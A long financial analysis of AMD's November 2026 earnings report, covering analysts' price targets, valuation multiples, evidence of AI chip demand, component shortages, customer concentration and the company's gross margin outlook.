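Moore was more cautious than most analysts about AMD's valuation, but not about its profits. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 2027 earnings went from 3% below the pre-report consensus to 17% above it, yet its $550 target was still 15% below the average target of $649.38 that StockAnalysis gave for 3 November. The average target was about 40 times the average forecast of 2027 earnings, compared with 29 times for Morgan Stanley. Other analysts raised their earnings estimates in the following days, which would have narrowed this gap.

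### What the other analysts did

Most notes on AMD came out on 4 and 5 November. The table's entries for HSBC and Raymond James come from 中国基金报's *AMD盘前大涨6%，特斯拉下挫* (2026), those for JPMorgan from 金融界's *小摩上调AMD目标价至575美元* (2026), and those for UBS from 中金在线's *大行评级｜瑞银：降AMD目标价至700美元，维持“买入”评级，供应链具韧性* (2026). The Jefferies target comes from *JEFFERIES stuft AMD auf 'Buy'* (2026) by the German news agency dpa-AFX, and the Oppenheimer target from EconoTimes' *Oppenheimer Upgrades AMD to Outperform, Sets $600 Price Target* (2026). Garza listed the notes from Cantor Fitzgerald, Wedbush and William Blair.

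| Firm and analyst | Date | Price target | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley (Joseph Moore) | 4 November | $510 → $550 | Equal weight, unchanged |
| HSBC | 4 November | $500 → $540 | |
| Raymond James | 4 November | $641 → $649 | |
| Jefferies (Blayne Curtis) | 4 November | $650, unchanged | Buy, unchanged |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | 4 November | $700 | Overweight, unchanged |
| Wedbush | 4 November | $600 | Outperform, unchanged |
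| William Blair | 4 November | | Market perform, unchanged |
| JPMorgan | 5 November | $550 → $575 | Neutral, unchanged |
| UBS | 5 November | Cut to $700 | Buy, unchanged |
| Oppenheimer (Rick Schafer) | 9 November | $600 | Perform → outperform |

The largest percentage increases came from firms with low targets. HSBC and Morgan Stanley each raised their targets by 8%, and JPMorgan raised its target by almost 5%. Raymond James, which already had a target of $641, raised it by 1%. Jefferies kept its target at $650, and UBS cut its target, which had been above $700.

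AMD's share price helps to explain this. The shares traded at about $518 on the evening of the report, above the old targets at Morgan Stanley and HSBC. An analyst whose target is below the market price is forecasting a loss for anyone who buys. That is hard to reconcile with a middle rating, so the analyst has to raise the target or lower the rating. Analysts with targets of $650 or $700 didn't face this choice because they were still far above the market price. The cautious firms may therefore have raised their targets to keep up with the share price as well as out of greater confidence in AMD.

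UBS lowered its price target even though it approved of the results. It thought AMD had done better than investors feared after Intel's forecast, because growth in server CPUs made up for the decline in PC chips, and it considered AMD's supply chain resilient. The most likely reason for the cut is a lower valuation multiple, since chip shares had fallen a long way by 5 November and analysts base their multiples partly on the prices of similar companies.

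Bank of America raised its price target for AMD, cut it, then raised it again. The first increase, to $720, came on 25 September, when AMD's shares reached a then-record $639, according to The Bull's *AMD Shares Hit All-Time High As Price Target Raised* (2026). The bank cited rising demand for CPUs from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Insider Monkey's *BofA Raised Its Earnings Estimates but Cut Its Target on AMD (AMD)* (2026) reported the cut on 11 November, after the sell-off. By 13 November, IT-Times' *Bank of America Studie zu AMD* (2026) was reporting a marked increase in the target. Between the two November articles, AMD published no new results, but it launched its Venice processors and its shares rose sharply.

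Oppenheimer's Rick Schafer forecast that Data Center revenue would grow by 135% in 2027 and make up 85% of AMD's sales. That sounds much more optimistic than AMD's own forecast of over 80%, but AMD's figure covers the whole company. If Data Center provides 65% of revenue in 2026, slightly more than its share in the third quarter, Schafer's forecasts imply the following for total revenue:

0.65 × 2.35 ÷ 0.85 = 1.80

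Schafer expected total revenue to grow by 80%, almost exactly as AMD had forecast, but revenue from PC, gaming and embedded chips to fall by nearly a quarter. Schafer's forecast for data centers was therefore higher than AMD's published minimum.

The share price may have influenced the timing of the upgrade. Oppenheimer's $600 target was 34% above AMD's close on 6 November, the last session before the upgrade, but less than 3% above the close on 12 November. By then, an analyst who rated AMD only on its expected gain would have had little reason to keep the new rating.

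### The average targets

An average price target is of little use without a date, because the gap between it and the share price can change by tens of percentage points in a few days. The first two rows of the table date from before AMD reported its results.

| Date | Measure | Target | AMD's close | Target above close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | MarketBeat average | $608.78 | $466.84 | 30% |
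| 3 November | S&P Global average, 53 analysts | $649.38 | $483.90 | 34% |
| 11 November | MarketBeat average | $642.47 | $552.90 | 16% |
| 12 November | Median of 56 analysts | $650 | about $585 | 11% |

MarketBeat and S&P Global collect price targets from different groups of analysts, so their averages differed by $41 even though they were only a day apart. That gap is larger than most of the increases individual firms made after the report. Comparing one company's average from before the report with the other's from afterwards would be a misleading way to measure how much analysts changed their targets.

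MarketBeat's average price target for AMD rose by 5.5% between 2 and 11 November. Morgan Stanley, HSBC, Raymond James and JPMorgan raised their targets by a total of $113, which explains only a small part of this rise. If all 43 analysts MarketBeat counted had targets, the increases must have added up to about $1,450. Many other analysts must therefore have raised their targets too, unless MarketBeat dropped some old, low ones from its average.

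The median price target, which very high targets do not distort, suggests a smaller change. It was $640.50 on 3 November, according to StockAnalysis, and $650 on 12 November, according to *Amd Share Price Faces $650 Target From 56 Analysts* (Rhodes, 2026). The two groups of analysts are not identical, but this 1.5% increase is much smaller than the change in Morgan Stanley's earnings estimate.

Published gaps between price targets and the share price can be out of date. On 12 November, Rhodes reported that the median target was 28% above the share price, which implies a price of about $508. AMD had closed at $552.90 the day before, so the gap was already below 18%. In *AMD's Data Center Sales Nearly Doubled and the Stock Is Jumping*, published on 6 November, Jadeja (2026) calculated that a target of $514.18 was 6% above AMD's close on 3 November. By then the latest close was $404.40, and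 the target was 27% above it.

Jadeja's target was about $13 lower than the one the 24/7 Wall St. model had produced before the report, but the model's rating had risen from hold to buy.

Ratings varied less than targets. About four in five analysts or more recommended AMD in all three counts, with 34 favorable ratings out of 43 at MarketBeat, 43 out of 53 at S&P Global, and 49 out of 56 at Rhodes. MarketBeat had one sell rating and S&P Global had none. MarketBeat's totals were the same on 11 November as on 2 November, although Oppenheimer had upgraded AMD in between. MarketBeat may not have counted the upgrade yet, or another firm's rating change may have offset it.

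### Whether AMD's shares were expensive

AMD's earnings are growing so quickly that its price-to-earnings multiple depends mostly on which year's earnings an investor uses. The table below shows the 3 November closing price, $483.90, divided by several measures of earnings per share.

| Earnings used | Earnings per share | Multiple at $483.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.17 | 116 |
| Latest four quarters, implied by MarketBeat | $4.60 | 105 |
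| 2026, consensus on 3 November | $7.63 | 63 |
| 2027, consensus on 3 November | $16.07 | 30 |
| 2027, Morgan Stanley after the report | $18.77 | 26 |
| 2028, Morgan Stanley after the report | $27.59 | 18 |

Investors who favor AMD mostly look at 2027. Analysts' consensus forecast was that AMD would earn nearly four times as much that year as it did in 2025, so its past earnings are a poor guide to its future profits. Jadeja acknowledged that the 24/7 Wall St. target would look too low if AMD achieved 80% growth, and gave a target of $682.33 for a favorable case.

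Skeptics point out that AMD has yet to earn this money. Jadeja put AMD at 182 times past earnings, compared with 42 for Nvidia. Other sources gave AMD a lower multiple, including MarketBeat, which put it at 125 on 2 November and 120 on 11 November. A multiple of 182 implies earnings of about $2.66 a share at the 3 November close, so 24/7 Wall St. probably used an older earnings period than MarketBeat. MarketBeat's multiple fell although the share price rose, because the strong third quarter replaced a weaker one in the calculation. AMD was far more expensive than Nvidia on past earnings by either measure, but its multiple varies too much between the two websites to be a reliable basis for judging the shares.

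Some investors try to account for growth with the price/earnings-to-growth (PEG) ratio, which divides the multiple by the expected yearly growth in earnings. A ratio well above 1 usually suggests an expensive share. Garza gave 4.90 for AMD, which, with a multiple of 120, implies earnings growth of about 25% a year. The consensus expected earnings to more than double in 2027 alone, so the ratio makes AMD look expensive largely because it is based on much slower growth than analysts expected. The growth rate may cover a longer period, over which growth would slow, but it would still leave out most of what AMD had just told investors.

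A better argument for caution is that the share price already reflects expectations of rapid growth. AMD's multiple of 30 on 2027 earnings is fairly moderate only if earnings rise from $7.63 a share to $16.07 in a year. If AMD earned a quarter less than that, about $12 a share, the shares would be worth about $360 at the same multiple. But investors would probably also pay a lower multiple if growth slowed, and at 20 times earnings the shares would be worth about $240, half their price on 3 November. The same effect could raise the share price if earnings beat the forecasts.

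Moore thought AMD's valuation premium over Nvidia was too wide. Morgan Stanley expects AI accelerators to provide 42% of AMD's revenue in 2027 and 46% in 2028. Nvidia, which leads that market, traded at about 10 times its expected 2028 earnings, while the bank's own target valued AMD at about 20 times. Moore thought AMD's execution in server CPUs was excellent, but doubted that even 100% growth there would keep pace with rival processors based on Arm designs.

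Valuing the two parts of AMD separately makes the objection clearer. If accelerators provide 46% of AMD's 2028 earnings and should trade at Nvidia's multiple of 10, the rest of the company must be worth about 28 times its earnings to justify a multiple of 20 for the whole. AMD traded at almost 18 times its 2028 earnings on 3 November, which implies a multiple of about 24 for the rest. Both figures are high for a group that includes shrinking PC and gaming businesses. They would be somewhat lower if AMD earns a lower profit margin on accelerators than on its other chips, since accelerators would then provide less of its earnings.

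Nvidia's multiple may be so low because investors doubt that customers will keep spending so much on AI. Many of the same customers buy AMD's accelerators, so this doubt should lower AMD's multiple too. AMD's supporters can reply that it still deserves a higher multiple than Nvidia because it is smaller and has more market share to win. Moore's comparison is harder to dismiss than the multiple of past earnings, because it uses the same future year for both companies and so already allows for AMD's faster growth until then.

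On 3 November, price targets in S&P Global's data ranged from $430 to $1,250. Different earnings forecasts can't explain all of that gap. A price of $1,250 would be 53 times even the highest 2027 earnings forecast that Richmond found before the report, $23.66 a share. The analyst behind that target must have expected either a very high multiple or several more years of rapid growth.

### How reliable price targets are

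Price targets are usually too high. Brav and Lehavy (2003), in *An Empirical Analysis of Analysts' Target Prices*, found that American analysts' targets in the late 1990s were on average 28% above the current share price, far more than shares usually gain in a year. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, found that the returns analysts predicted from 2000 to 2009 were about 15 percentage points higher than actual returns. Only 38% of shares were at or above their target after 12 months, though 64% reached it at some point during the year. Analysts who had been accurate in the past were only slightly more likely to be accurate the next time.

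AMD's average price target on 3 November was 34% above the share price, so the optimism about AMD was not unusual. An investor who subtracted 15 points would expect a gain of 19%. This adjustment is rough because the research covers thousands of companies in another period, and the error for a single volatile share can be several times the average bias.

Analysts have incentives to be optimistic. Their employers may want to sell banking services to the companies they cover, and executives may be less willing to talk to analysts who publish harsh reports. Analysts also tend to cover companies they like and drop those they don't, which removes some of the lowest targets from the average.

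Changes in targets can still be informative. Brav and Lehavy found that share prices react when analysts revise their targets, even after allowing for changes to ratings and earnings forecasts published at the same time. The direction of the revisions after AMD's report is therefore more useful than the average target of about $640. But some revisions simply follow the share price. 东方财富网's *Melius Research下调AMD目标价* (2026) reported that Melius Research cut its target from $660 to $600 on 2 November, one trading day after AMD's shares fell 11% and before AMD published its results. Citigroup had raised its target from $575 to $800 in early October, less than two weeks after the shares reached a record.

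Within two days of the report, AMD's shares had fallen below all 53 price targets that S&P Global had collected on 3 November, closing at $404.40 on 5 November. The targets are forecasts for a year ahead, so they can't be judged until November 2027.

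## What the forecast was taken to say about AI chip demand

Many commentators treated AMD's $17 billion forecast as evidence that demand for AI chips was still growing across the industry. They were probably right about demand in late 2026, but the forecast was fairly weak evidence for it, because AMD's data-center revenue is less than a tenth of Nvidia's and a shortage of parts limits how much AMD can ship. Nvidia's results two weeks later were much better evidence. Neither company's results show whether the buyers will profit from the chips.

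The commentators inferred from AMD's forecast that its customers had ordered more chips and so planned to spend more on data centers, which should benefit other chipmakers too. But AMD's sales could also rise because it has obtained more parts or is taking business from competitors, and customers could order chips before they have anywhere to install them.

### Helios, Venice and the growing use of AI models

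AMD's forecast depends on two products that it only recently began to ship in volume. A Helios rack contains accelerators, Venice CPUs, HBM4 memory and Vulcano networking, according to S&P Global (2026). HBM4 is the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an accelerator and supplies it with data quickly. A customer who buys a complete rack pays AMD for CPUs and networking as well as accelerators. Su expected Helios deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, as HPE, Dell, Lenovo and other server makers began to ship systems.

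The forecast implies faster growth in data centers than in the company as a whole. AMD's other businesses brought in revenue of $4.83 billion in the third quarter. If they bring in the same in the fourth, Data Center revenue must rise 42%, from $8.55 billion to about $12.2 billion, for AMD to reach $17 billion. It must rise further if PC chip sales fall. AMD expected accelerators to bring in more than server CPUs, which would put accelerator revenue at over $6 billion.

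Much of the 42% increase must come from the timing of production. Customers' need for computing power is unlikely to have risen that much in three months, but a factory that has just started making a new rack can multiply its output in a quarter. Customers had agreed to buy many of these racks long before. In November 2025, AMD reported that OpenAI would install six gigawatts of its accelerators, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026, and that Oracle would offer a large Helios cluster to its cloud customers. In November 2026, investors learned that AMD was delivering on time and that customers had enlarged their plans since August.

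Venice is at an earlier stage. Kovar reported that AMD began shipping the processors for revenue in the third quarter and that cloud providers were installing them in the fourth, before offering them to their own customers in early 2027. Server makers had committed to more than 240 designs that use Venice, 20% more than for Turin, the previous generation. Su described early demand as the strongest for any new EPYC generation. The number of designs indicates what server makers expect to sell, not how many orders have been placed.

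Su also gave a reason for the higher demand for both kinds of chip. Developers first train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data, then run it to answer questions or do tasks, which is called inference. Training needs a great deal of computing power for a limited time, while the computing power needed for inference grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Reuters attributed AMD's growth to a shift toward inference, which had raised demand for both accelerators and CPUs.

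The demand for CPUs comes largely from AI agents. When an agent books a trip or fixes a program, the model that decides what to do next usually runs on accelerators, but the web browser, the database and the program being fixed run on CPUs. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) says that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs. That is true of the ordinary software an agent uses, but large models still run mostly on accelerators, so agents add to accelerator demand instead of replacing it.

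Su's main examples were two personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. More than 10 million people activated Muse in its first six weeks, according to 东方财富网's record of the call. AMD's server CPU revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, both from cloud companies and from other businesses, although AMD had forecast growth of a little over 80%. Relabeling ordinary CPU sales as AI sales would not have made AMD beat its forecast by so much. But AMD did not publish how much of the growth came from agents, and some of it came from customers who would once have bought from Intel.

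CPU sales are in one respect a better gauge of AI demand than AMD's accelerator sales, because AI systems need CPUs whichever accelerators they use. AMD's accelerator sales depend on how well it competes with Nvidia and with custom chips. OpenAI, for example, chose AMD's EPYC processors to control the first systems built around its own custom accelerators, so AMD earns money from those systems without supplying the accelerators.

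AMD's estimates of future markets are much weaker evidence, because the company has an interest in making them large and nobody can check them for years. It has put the market for AI accelerators and systems at $1.4 trillion in 2030, and the market for server CPUs at about $220 billion.

### The customers using the first racks

AMD named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as the lead customers for Helios. Su said they had brought their first racks online quickly and were running their latest models on them. These companies can afford to test many suppliers' chips and know Nvidia's products well, so they would probably have found any serious faults in Helios early.

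Dina wrote that Meta had said its racks were running, but Reuters described Meta as still testing its initial systems. Both could be accurate, because a company can test a new system's reliability by running real work on it. Either way, a few working racks are evidence that the product works, but not that the customer needs thousands more.

(The racks at Meta are Helios racks, though Wheatley called them "Helion". Helion is a separate AMD design built around Venice, and one version holds up to 144 of the processors and no accelerators.)

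The long contracts are better evidence of the size of demand. In February, Meta agreed to buy up to $60 billion of AMD's AI chips over five years. The deal also lets Meta acquire AMD shares, so it had a reason to sign besides the chips. AMD has also invested in some of its customers, with a $5 billion commitment to Anthropic and $1 billion for Meta. These sums are small compared with what the companies spend on computing, but they make the orders a slightly less independent measure of demand.

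### The optimistic reading

Jake Behan of Direxion thought AMD's report reflected continuing demand for AI infrastructure and "real" revenue, MarketWatch reported. Investors had been asking whether the enormous plans for data centers would turn into sales, and AMD had recorded $8.5 billion of data-center sales in a quarter. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at Emarketer, expected AMD's performance to encourage investors in AI companies generally. 金融界's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026) described the fourth-quarter forecast as a sign that demand for AI infrastructure was accelerating.

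Behan's point is correct but limited. AMD's revenue is real, because customers received chips and owe money for them, but those customers may or may not earn that money back.

Shares of Arm, which designs CPUs, rose more than 4% in extended trading after AMD's report, and Intel and Nvidia each rose about 2%, according to MarketWatch. These gains are fairly good evidence that investors took the report as news about total demand. All three companies compete with AMD in some way, so their shares should have fallen if investors had thought that AMD was only taking sales from competitors.

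The size of the effect is uncertain. 郑 later put Nvidia's evening gain at only 0.72%. Nvidia was worth $4.98 trillion, so even that would be about $36 billion. However, evening prices come from few trades. Intel's shares had fallen more than 25% a few days earlier and may have been recovering anyway. Super Micro, which builds AI servers, also published good results the same afternoon as AMD.

By the next morning, it was even harder to attribute market gains to AMD. Duprey (2026), in *Stock Market Today*, attributed a rise of about 1% in an S&P 500 fund before the market opened to AMD's results, which had "eased" fears about AI spending. But investors had also learned the election results overnight. They were still judging AI suppliers individually. Arista, which makes network switches for data centers, rose 11% after a strong forecast, while Astera Labs, which makes chips that connect processors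 in data centers, fell although its revenue had grown by 154%. Nvidia's gain from the previous evening did not last, and its shares fell 3.2% in Wednesday's regular session.

### Whether AMD's growth reflects the whole industry

AMD is too small for its sales to reveal much about the industry. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its total revenue had risen by $19.6 billion in three months, which is more than AMD's revenue for a whole quarter. AMD's forecast was $770 million above what analysts had expected, a difference equal to 0.7% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue. Customers could have produced that difference by moving less than 1% of their Nvidia orders to AMD, without any increase in total demand.

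Nvidia's results on 17 November largely ruled out the explanation that AMD was growing at Nvidia's expense. Nvidia's data-center revenue had grown by 110% in a year, faster than AMD's 97%. Its total revenue was 7% above the $108 billion midpoint of its forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026), while AMD had beaten the midpoint of its own forecast by 3%.

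Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter was less impressive than it looked because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Nvidia expected revenue of $130 billion, up 12% from the previous quarter. If sales are spread evenly, 13 weeks would bring in about $120.7 billion, an increase of only 4%. Three months earlier, Nvidia's forecast had implied growth of 12% without an extra week. Nvidia often beats its forecasts, and a shortage of parts may be holding it back while it starts to ship Vera Rubin, its new generation of systems. Even so, the forecast confirms that demand was accelerating only if the extra week is ignored.

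Nvidia was more confident about the longer term. It raised its revenue growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That fiscal year nearly matches calendar 2027, for which AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%. The two companies compete for many of the same customers, so their similar forecasts are better evidence of rising demand than either would be alone. But both have reasons to be optimistic in public, and they may be relying on the same customers' plans.

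The cloud companies' spending plans are a more independent check. The companies had published them the week before, so they were not new information on 3 November. The table shows their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. Microsoft's third-quarter figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and the rest come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

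| Company | Third-quarter spending | 2026 forecast in July | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

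Together the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year forecasts barely changed between July and October, so they do not explain why AMD's fourth-quarter forecast was higher than analysts expected, but they are consistent with strong sales at the end of the year. Google had spent $132 billion by the end of September and Meta $86 billion. To reach even the bottom of their forecast ranges, Google would have to spend 23% more in the fourth quarter than in the third, and Meta 41% more. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion, an increase of at least 11%.

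For 2027, Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thought the four companies would probably spend a trillion dollars between them. That would be 37% more than in 2026, but only about half the growth that AMD and Nvidia forecast.

In dollars, growth of 80% would add about $42 billion to AMD's revenue in 2027. Nvidia's revenue for its last two reported quarters and its forecast for the next add up to $342 billion. Its revenue in the first quarter of its financial year was probably at least $57 billion, the total for the third quarter of the year before, so growth of 75% would add about $300 billion or more. Together, the two chipmakers' revenue would rise by at least $340 billion. Fitzgerald's estimate implies that the four cloud companies will spend $270 billion more, and they also have to pay for buildings, power equipment and chips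 of their own design. The comparison is rough because the companies' financial years differ and Fitzgerald gave a round number, but either the four will spend much more than a trillion dollars or other buyers must supply a good part of the growth.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that other buyers are already doing so. Its third-quarter data-center revenue included $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from other customers, such as specialist AI clouds and industrial companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue from the second group had almost tripled in a year, and its share of the total had risen from about 31% to 44%. This gives AMD more customers to win, but it is also a risk because specialist clouds such as CoreWeave depend much more on borrowed money than Google or Microsoft do.

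Nvidia's share price was a poor guide to how investors saw AI chip demand. *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the shares rose 2.3% in extended trading after the results. But on 19 November they fell 3.3%, their sixth straight daily loss, while the S&P 500 lost 2%, according to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*. The losses began on the day Huang resigned. Investors could have believed what Nvidia reported about demand and still sold because they worried about who would run the company.

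### Shortages of memory and other parts

Su told analysts that "demand is higher than supply". Investors usually take such a remark as good news, and it does make AMD's forecast safer, because if one customer cancels, AMD can sell the chips to another. But a company that can sell everything it makes will forecast what it expects to make, so the forecast measures AMD's expected supply rather than demand for its chips. Su gave two reasons for raising AMD's 2027 outlook, larger customer plans and more supply, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

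The limits apply at several stages of production. AMD designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them on silicon wafers. Other suppliers provide memory and the substrates that connect a chip to its circuit board. Advanced packaging then joins the processors and memory into one component. A missing part at any stage can delay a finished rack. High-bandwidth memory is especially scarce, and prices were reportedly rising for other components as well as memory.

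Wheatley wrote that Su had denied that AMD shared Intel's difficulty in meeting demand. After meeting suppliers in Taiwan in October, Su said AMD would substantially increase its supply in 2027. There could still be a shortage, because AMD may have secured enough parts to meet its forecast but not enough to fill every order its customers would like to place.

AMD competes for memory and packaging with Nvidia, a much larger buyer, whose commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. That increase is some of the strongest evidence of demand in November, because Nvidia would lose a great deal of money if it had to pay for parts it couldn't use. But the same commitments could make it harder for AMD to get the supplies it needs, which could hold back its sales.

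Shortages can also exaggerate demand. Buyers who fear they won't get enough chips sometimes order from several suppliers and later cancel what they don't need, as happened in earlier chip shortages. AMD's close planning with its customers makes this less likely for Helios. Su said AMD knew which data centers its accelerators were going to, and a customer would struggle to assign the same floor space to two suppliers' racks for long.

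Hsiao (2026), in *AMD expects more than 80% revenue growth in 2027*, thought that AMD's growth increasingly depended on delivering systems at scale. The near-term risk seems to lie more in delivery than in a lack of orders, because assembling a rack is harder than making a chip and AMD has only just begun to do it in volume.

### Land, power and the pace of construction

On the call, an analyst asked whether customers would have the money and land for the roughly three gigawatts of AMD systems they planned to install in 2027. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Su replied that AMD had planned the expansion with its customers and had a good picture of the land, power and buildings they would have that year.

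Su is better placed to know this than any outside analyst. But she answered on Tuesday evening, before the election raised the prospect of limits on construction. Her answer also covered only 2027, while UBS was most concerned about capacity due in 2028, the year Morgan Stanley had used for its price target.

Scott Chronert, head of US equity strategy at Citi Research, made the opposite case the next day. If the pace of construction changes, he said in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, "you begin to change the fundamental trajectory for many of those suppliers". He was talking about suppliers in general and did not dispute AMD's figures. A construction delay would hurt AMD even if every customer still wanted its chips.

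Morgan Stanley expected AMD to earn $40 billion from accelerators in 2027. Spread over three gigawatts, that is about $13 billion per gigawatt. As a rough estimate, if customers had to postpone half a gigawatt until 2028, AMD's 2027 revenue would be nearly $7 billion lower, and its growth for the year would fall from 80% to about 67%. Most of the money would still arrive later.

Such delays had already begun. On a call in October, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company had cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-center capacity to it. She also said that demand still exceeded supply. Her statements support Chronert's argument because they show that a customer can want more computing power than it can get and still spend less than it planned. But the cut was only 3%, and Microsoft's spending was still rising.

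AMD has customers waiting, so if Microsoft cannot install a rack, AMD may be able to sell it to Meta. That offers some protection if one building is late, but not if several states restrict construction at once, because all of AMD's large customers would then be short of space.

### Dependence on a few buyers

Demand from the five lead customers for Helios is less independent than it appears. Microsoft and Oracle buy chips partly to rent computing power to AI companies, including OpenAI. If OpenAI grew more slowly than it expected, it might need fewer racks of its own and rent less from both.

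The contracts are also large compared with AMD's sales. If Meta spread the full $60 billion evenly over five years, it would pay AMD $12 billion a year, or 30% of what Morgan Stanley expected AMD to earn from accelerators in 2027. OpenAI's six gigawatts are twice what all of AMD's customers planned to install that year. A change of plan at either company could make the forecast wrong, regardless of demand elsewhere.

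Customers of this size can also design their own chips. OpenAI is already doing so, and Google has begun to sell systems based on its TPU accelerators. According to 东方财富网's record, AMD expects customers to weigh the cost of custom chips against how flexible they are and how soon they can be in use. AMD's accelerator sales could therefore disappoint even if total demand for AI computing keeps growing.

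Anthropic and OpenAI still rely on investors for much of the money they spend on computing, so AMD's sales to them depend partly on the stock market. Anthropic's first day as a listed company, 19 November, was reassuring because it showed that investors were still willing to finance one of the chipmakers' largest customers, even in a week when they were selling chipmakers' shares. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed about 17% higher that day although the wider market fell.

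### Whether the buyers will profit

AMD records revenue when it delivers a chip, months or years before anyone knows whether the customer will profit from using it. AMD's sales are therefore evidence of what customers believe about AI, which may be wrong.

Cloud companies' sales are better evidence of demand for AI chips. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%, according to Chittum. Customers were paying for computing power about as fast as the companies could install it. Amazon expected its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

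So far, though, spending has grown faster than the cash coming in. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell 70% in a year to $62 billion for the latest twelve months, and only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter. Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its results, partly because its search growth had slowed. Investors were worried about spending even though the growth of the cloud businesses was not in serious doubt.

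The spending may be profitable even though free cash flow is low. Google pays upfront for servers with useful lives of about six years. A company that doubles its purchases every year will be short of cash even if each server eventually makes money. But the shortage means the companies cannot keep increasing their spending at this rate without borrowing more or earning much more.

In the near term, chip sales may hold up even if returns on AI spending are poor. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases under agreements that run for several years. Many of these have nothing to do with AMD, but a large buyer with such commitments would find it difficult to stop quickly. If confidence in AI fell, AMD's share price would probably fall long before its revenue did.

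Su cited Meta's agent Muse as an example of rising demand, but it is uncertain whether Muse will be profitable. Meta told investors that Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, and that it expects to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It expects Muse to be profitable only after that improvement, and with more revenue. If Meta succeeds partly by cutting the computing power for each task to a tenth, people will have to give Muse more than ten times as many tasks before Meta needs more chips for it. That is possible for a product a few months old, since cheaper agents could attract many more users and take on longer work. But AMD's 2027 forecast depends on use growing faster than efficiency, and the third-quarter results could not show whether it would.

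## Doubts about margins, cash and shares promised to customers

AMD generated only $554 million of free cash flow on record third-quarter revenue of $13.38 billion, and it has promised up to 320 million shares to two of its largest customers, OpenAI and Meta. It also expects a slightly lower gross margin in the fourth quarter. The margin is the least serious of these problems, because AMD's total profit should still rise. AMD has been spending cash on parts, which it should recover if it sells the products it makes from them. The promised shares are harder to judge, because outsiders can't know how many chips OpenAI and Meta would have bought without them.

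### Why AMD expects a lower gross margin

Analysts seem to have worried more about the margin before the report than after it. Once AMD had forecast a margin of 55%, down from 56%, commentators paid more attention to its cash flow and to the shares promised to customers. The most specific later warning about profitability came from 东方财富网, whose summary of the call listed the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory and other components as a threat to AMD's profits.

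Gross margin is a percentage, so it can fall while gross profit in dollars rises. Selling complete racks has this effect because a rack contains many parts that AMD buys from other companies. Suppose AMD sells a chip for $100 that costs $42 to make, a 58% margin. If it adds $20 of parts from other companies and charges the customer $20 for them, revenue rises to $120 but gross profit stays at $58, so the margin falls to 48%.

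Accelerators probably also have lower margins than server CPUs, since they use expensive memory and AMD has to win customers from Nvidia. AMD does not publish margins for individual products, so the example below assumes 50% for accelerators and racks and 58% for everything else. The revenue split is also an estimate. According to Jadeja (2026), in *AMD Price Prediction*, AMD expected Data Center revenue to grow by about 50% in the fourth quarter, which would bring it to $12.8 billion. Accelerators should provide more than half of that.

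| | Third-quarter revenue | Gross profit | Fourth-quarter revenue | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and racks (50% margin) | $3.50 billion | $1.75 billion | $6.50 billion | $3.25 billion |
| Everything else (58% margin) | $9.88 billion | $5.73 billion | $10.50 billion | $6.09 billion |
| Total | $13.38 billion | $7.48 billion | $17.00 billion | $9.34 billion |
| Gross margin | | 55.9% | | 54.9% |

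In this example, the overall margin falls by a percentage point even though neither group of products becomes less profitable. Gross profit rises by $1.86 billion, or 25%. AMD's own totals imply the same increase, which is about 51 cents of gross profit for each extra dollar of revenue.

Su expected AMD's operating expenses to grow less than half as fast as its revenue, which would also help its operating margin. AMD's forecast implies an adjusted operating profit of about 33% of revenue in the fourth quarter, up from 29% in the third. Data Center's operating margin had already risen from 25% to 34% in a year.

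Expensive memory would be a worse reason for a lower margin, because it would reduce the profit on products that AMD already sells. According to 东方财富网's summary, AMD's answer is to compete on the total cost of buying and running a rack. If Helios does more work per dollar than rival systems, customers may accept a higher price. Nvidia also has to pay more for memory, which limits how far it can undercut AMD.

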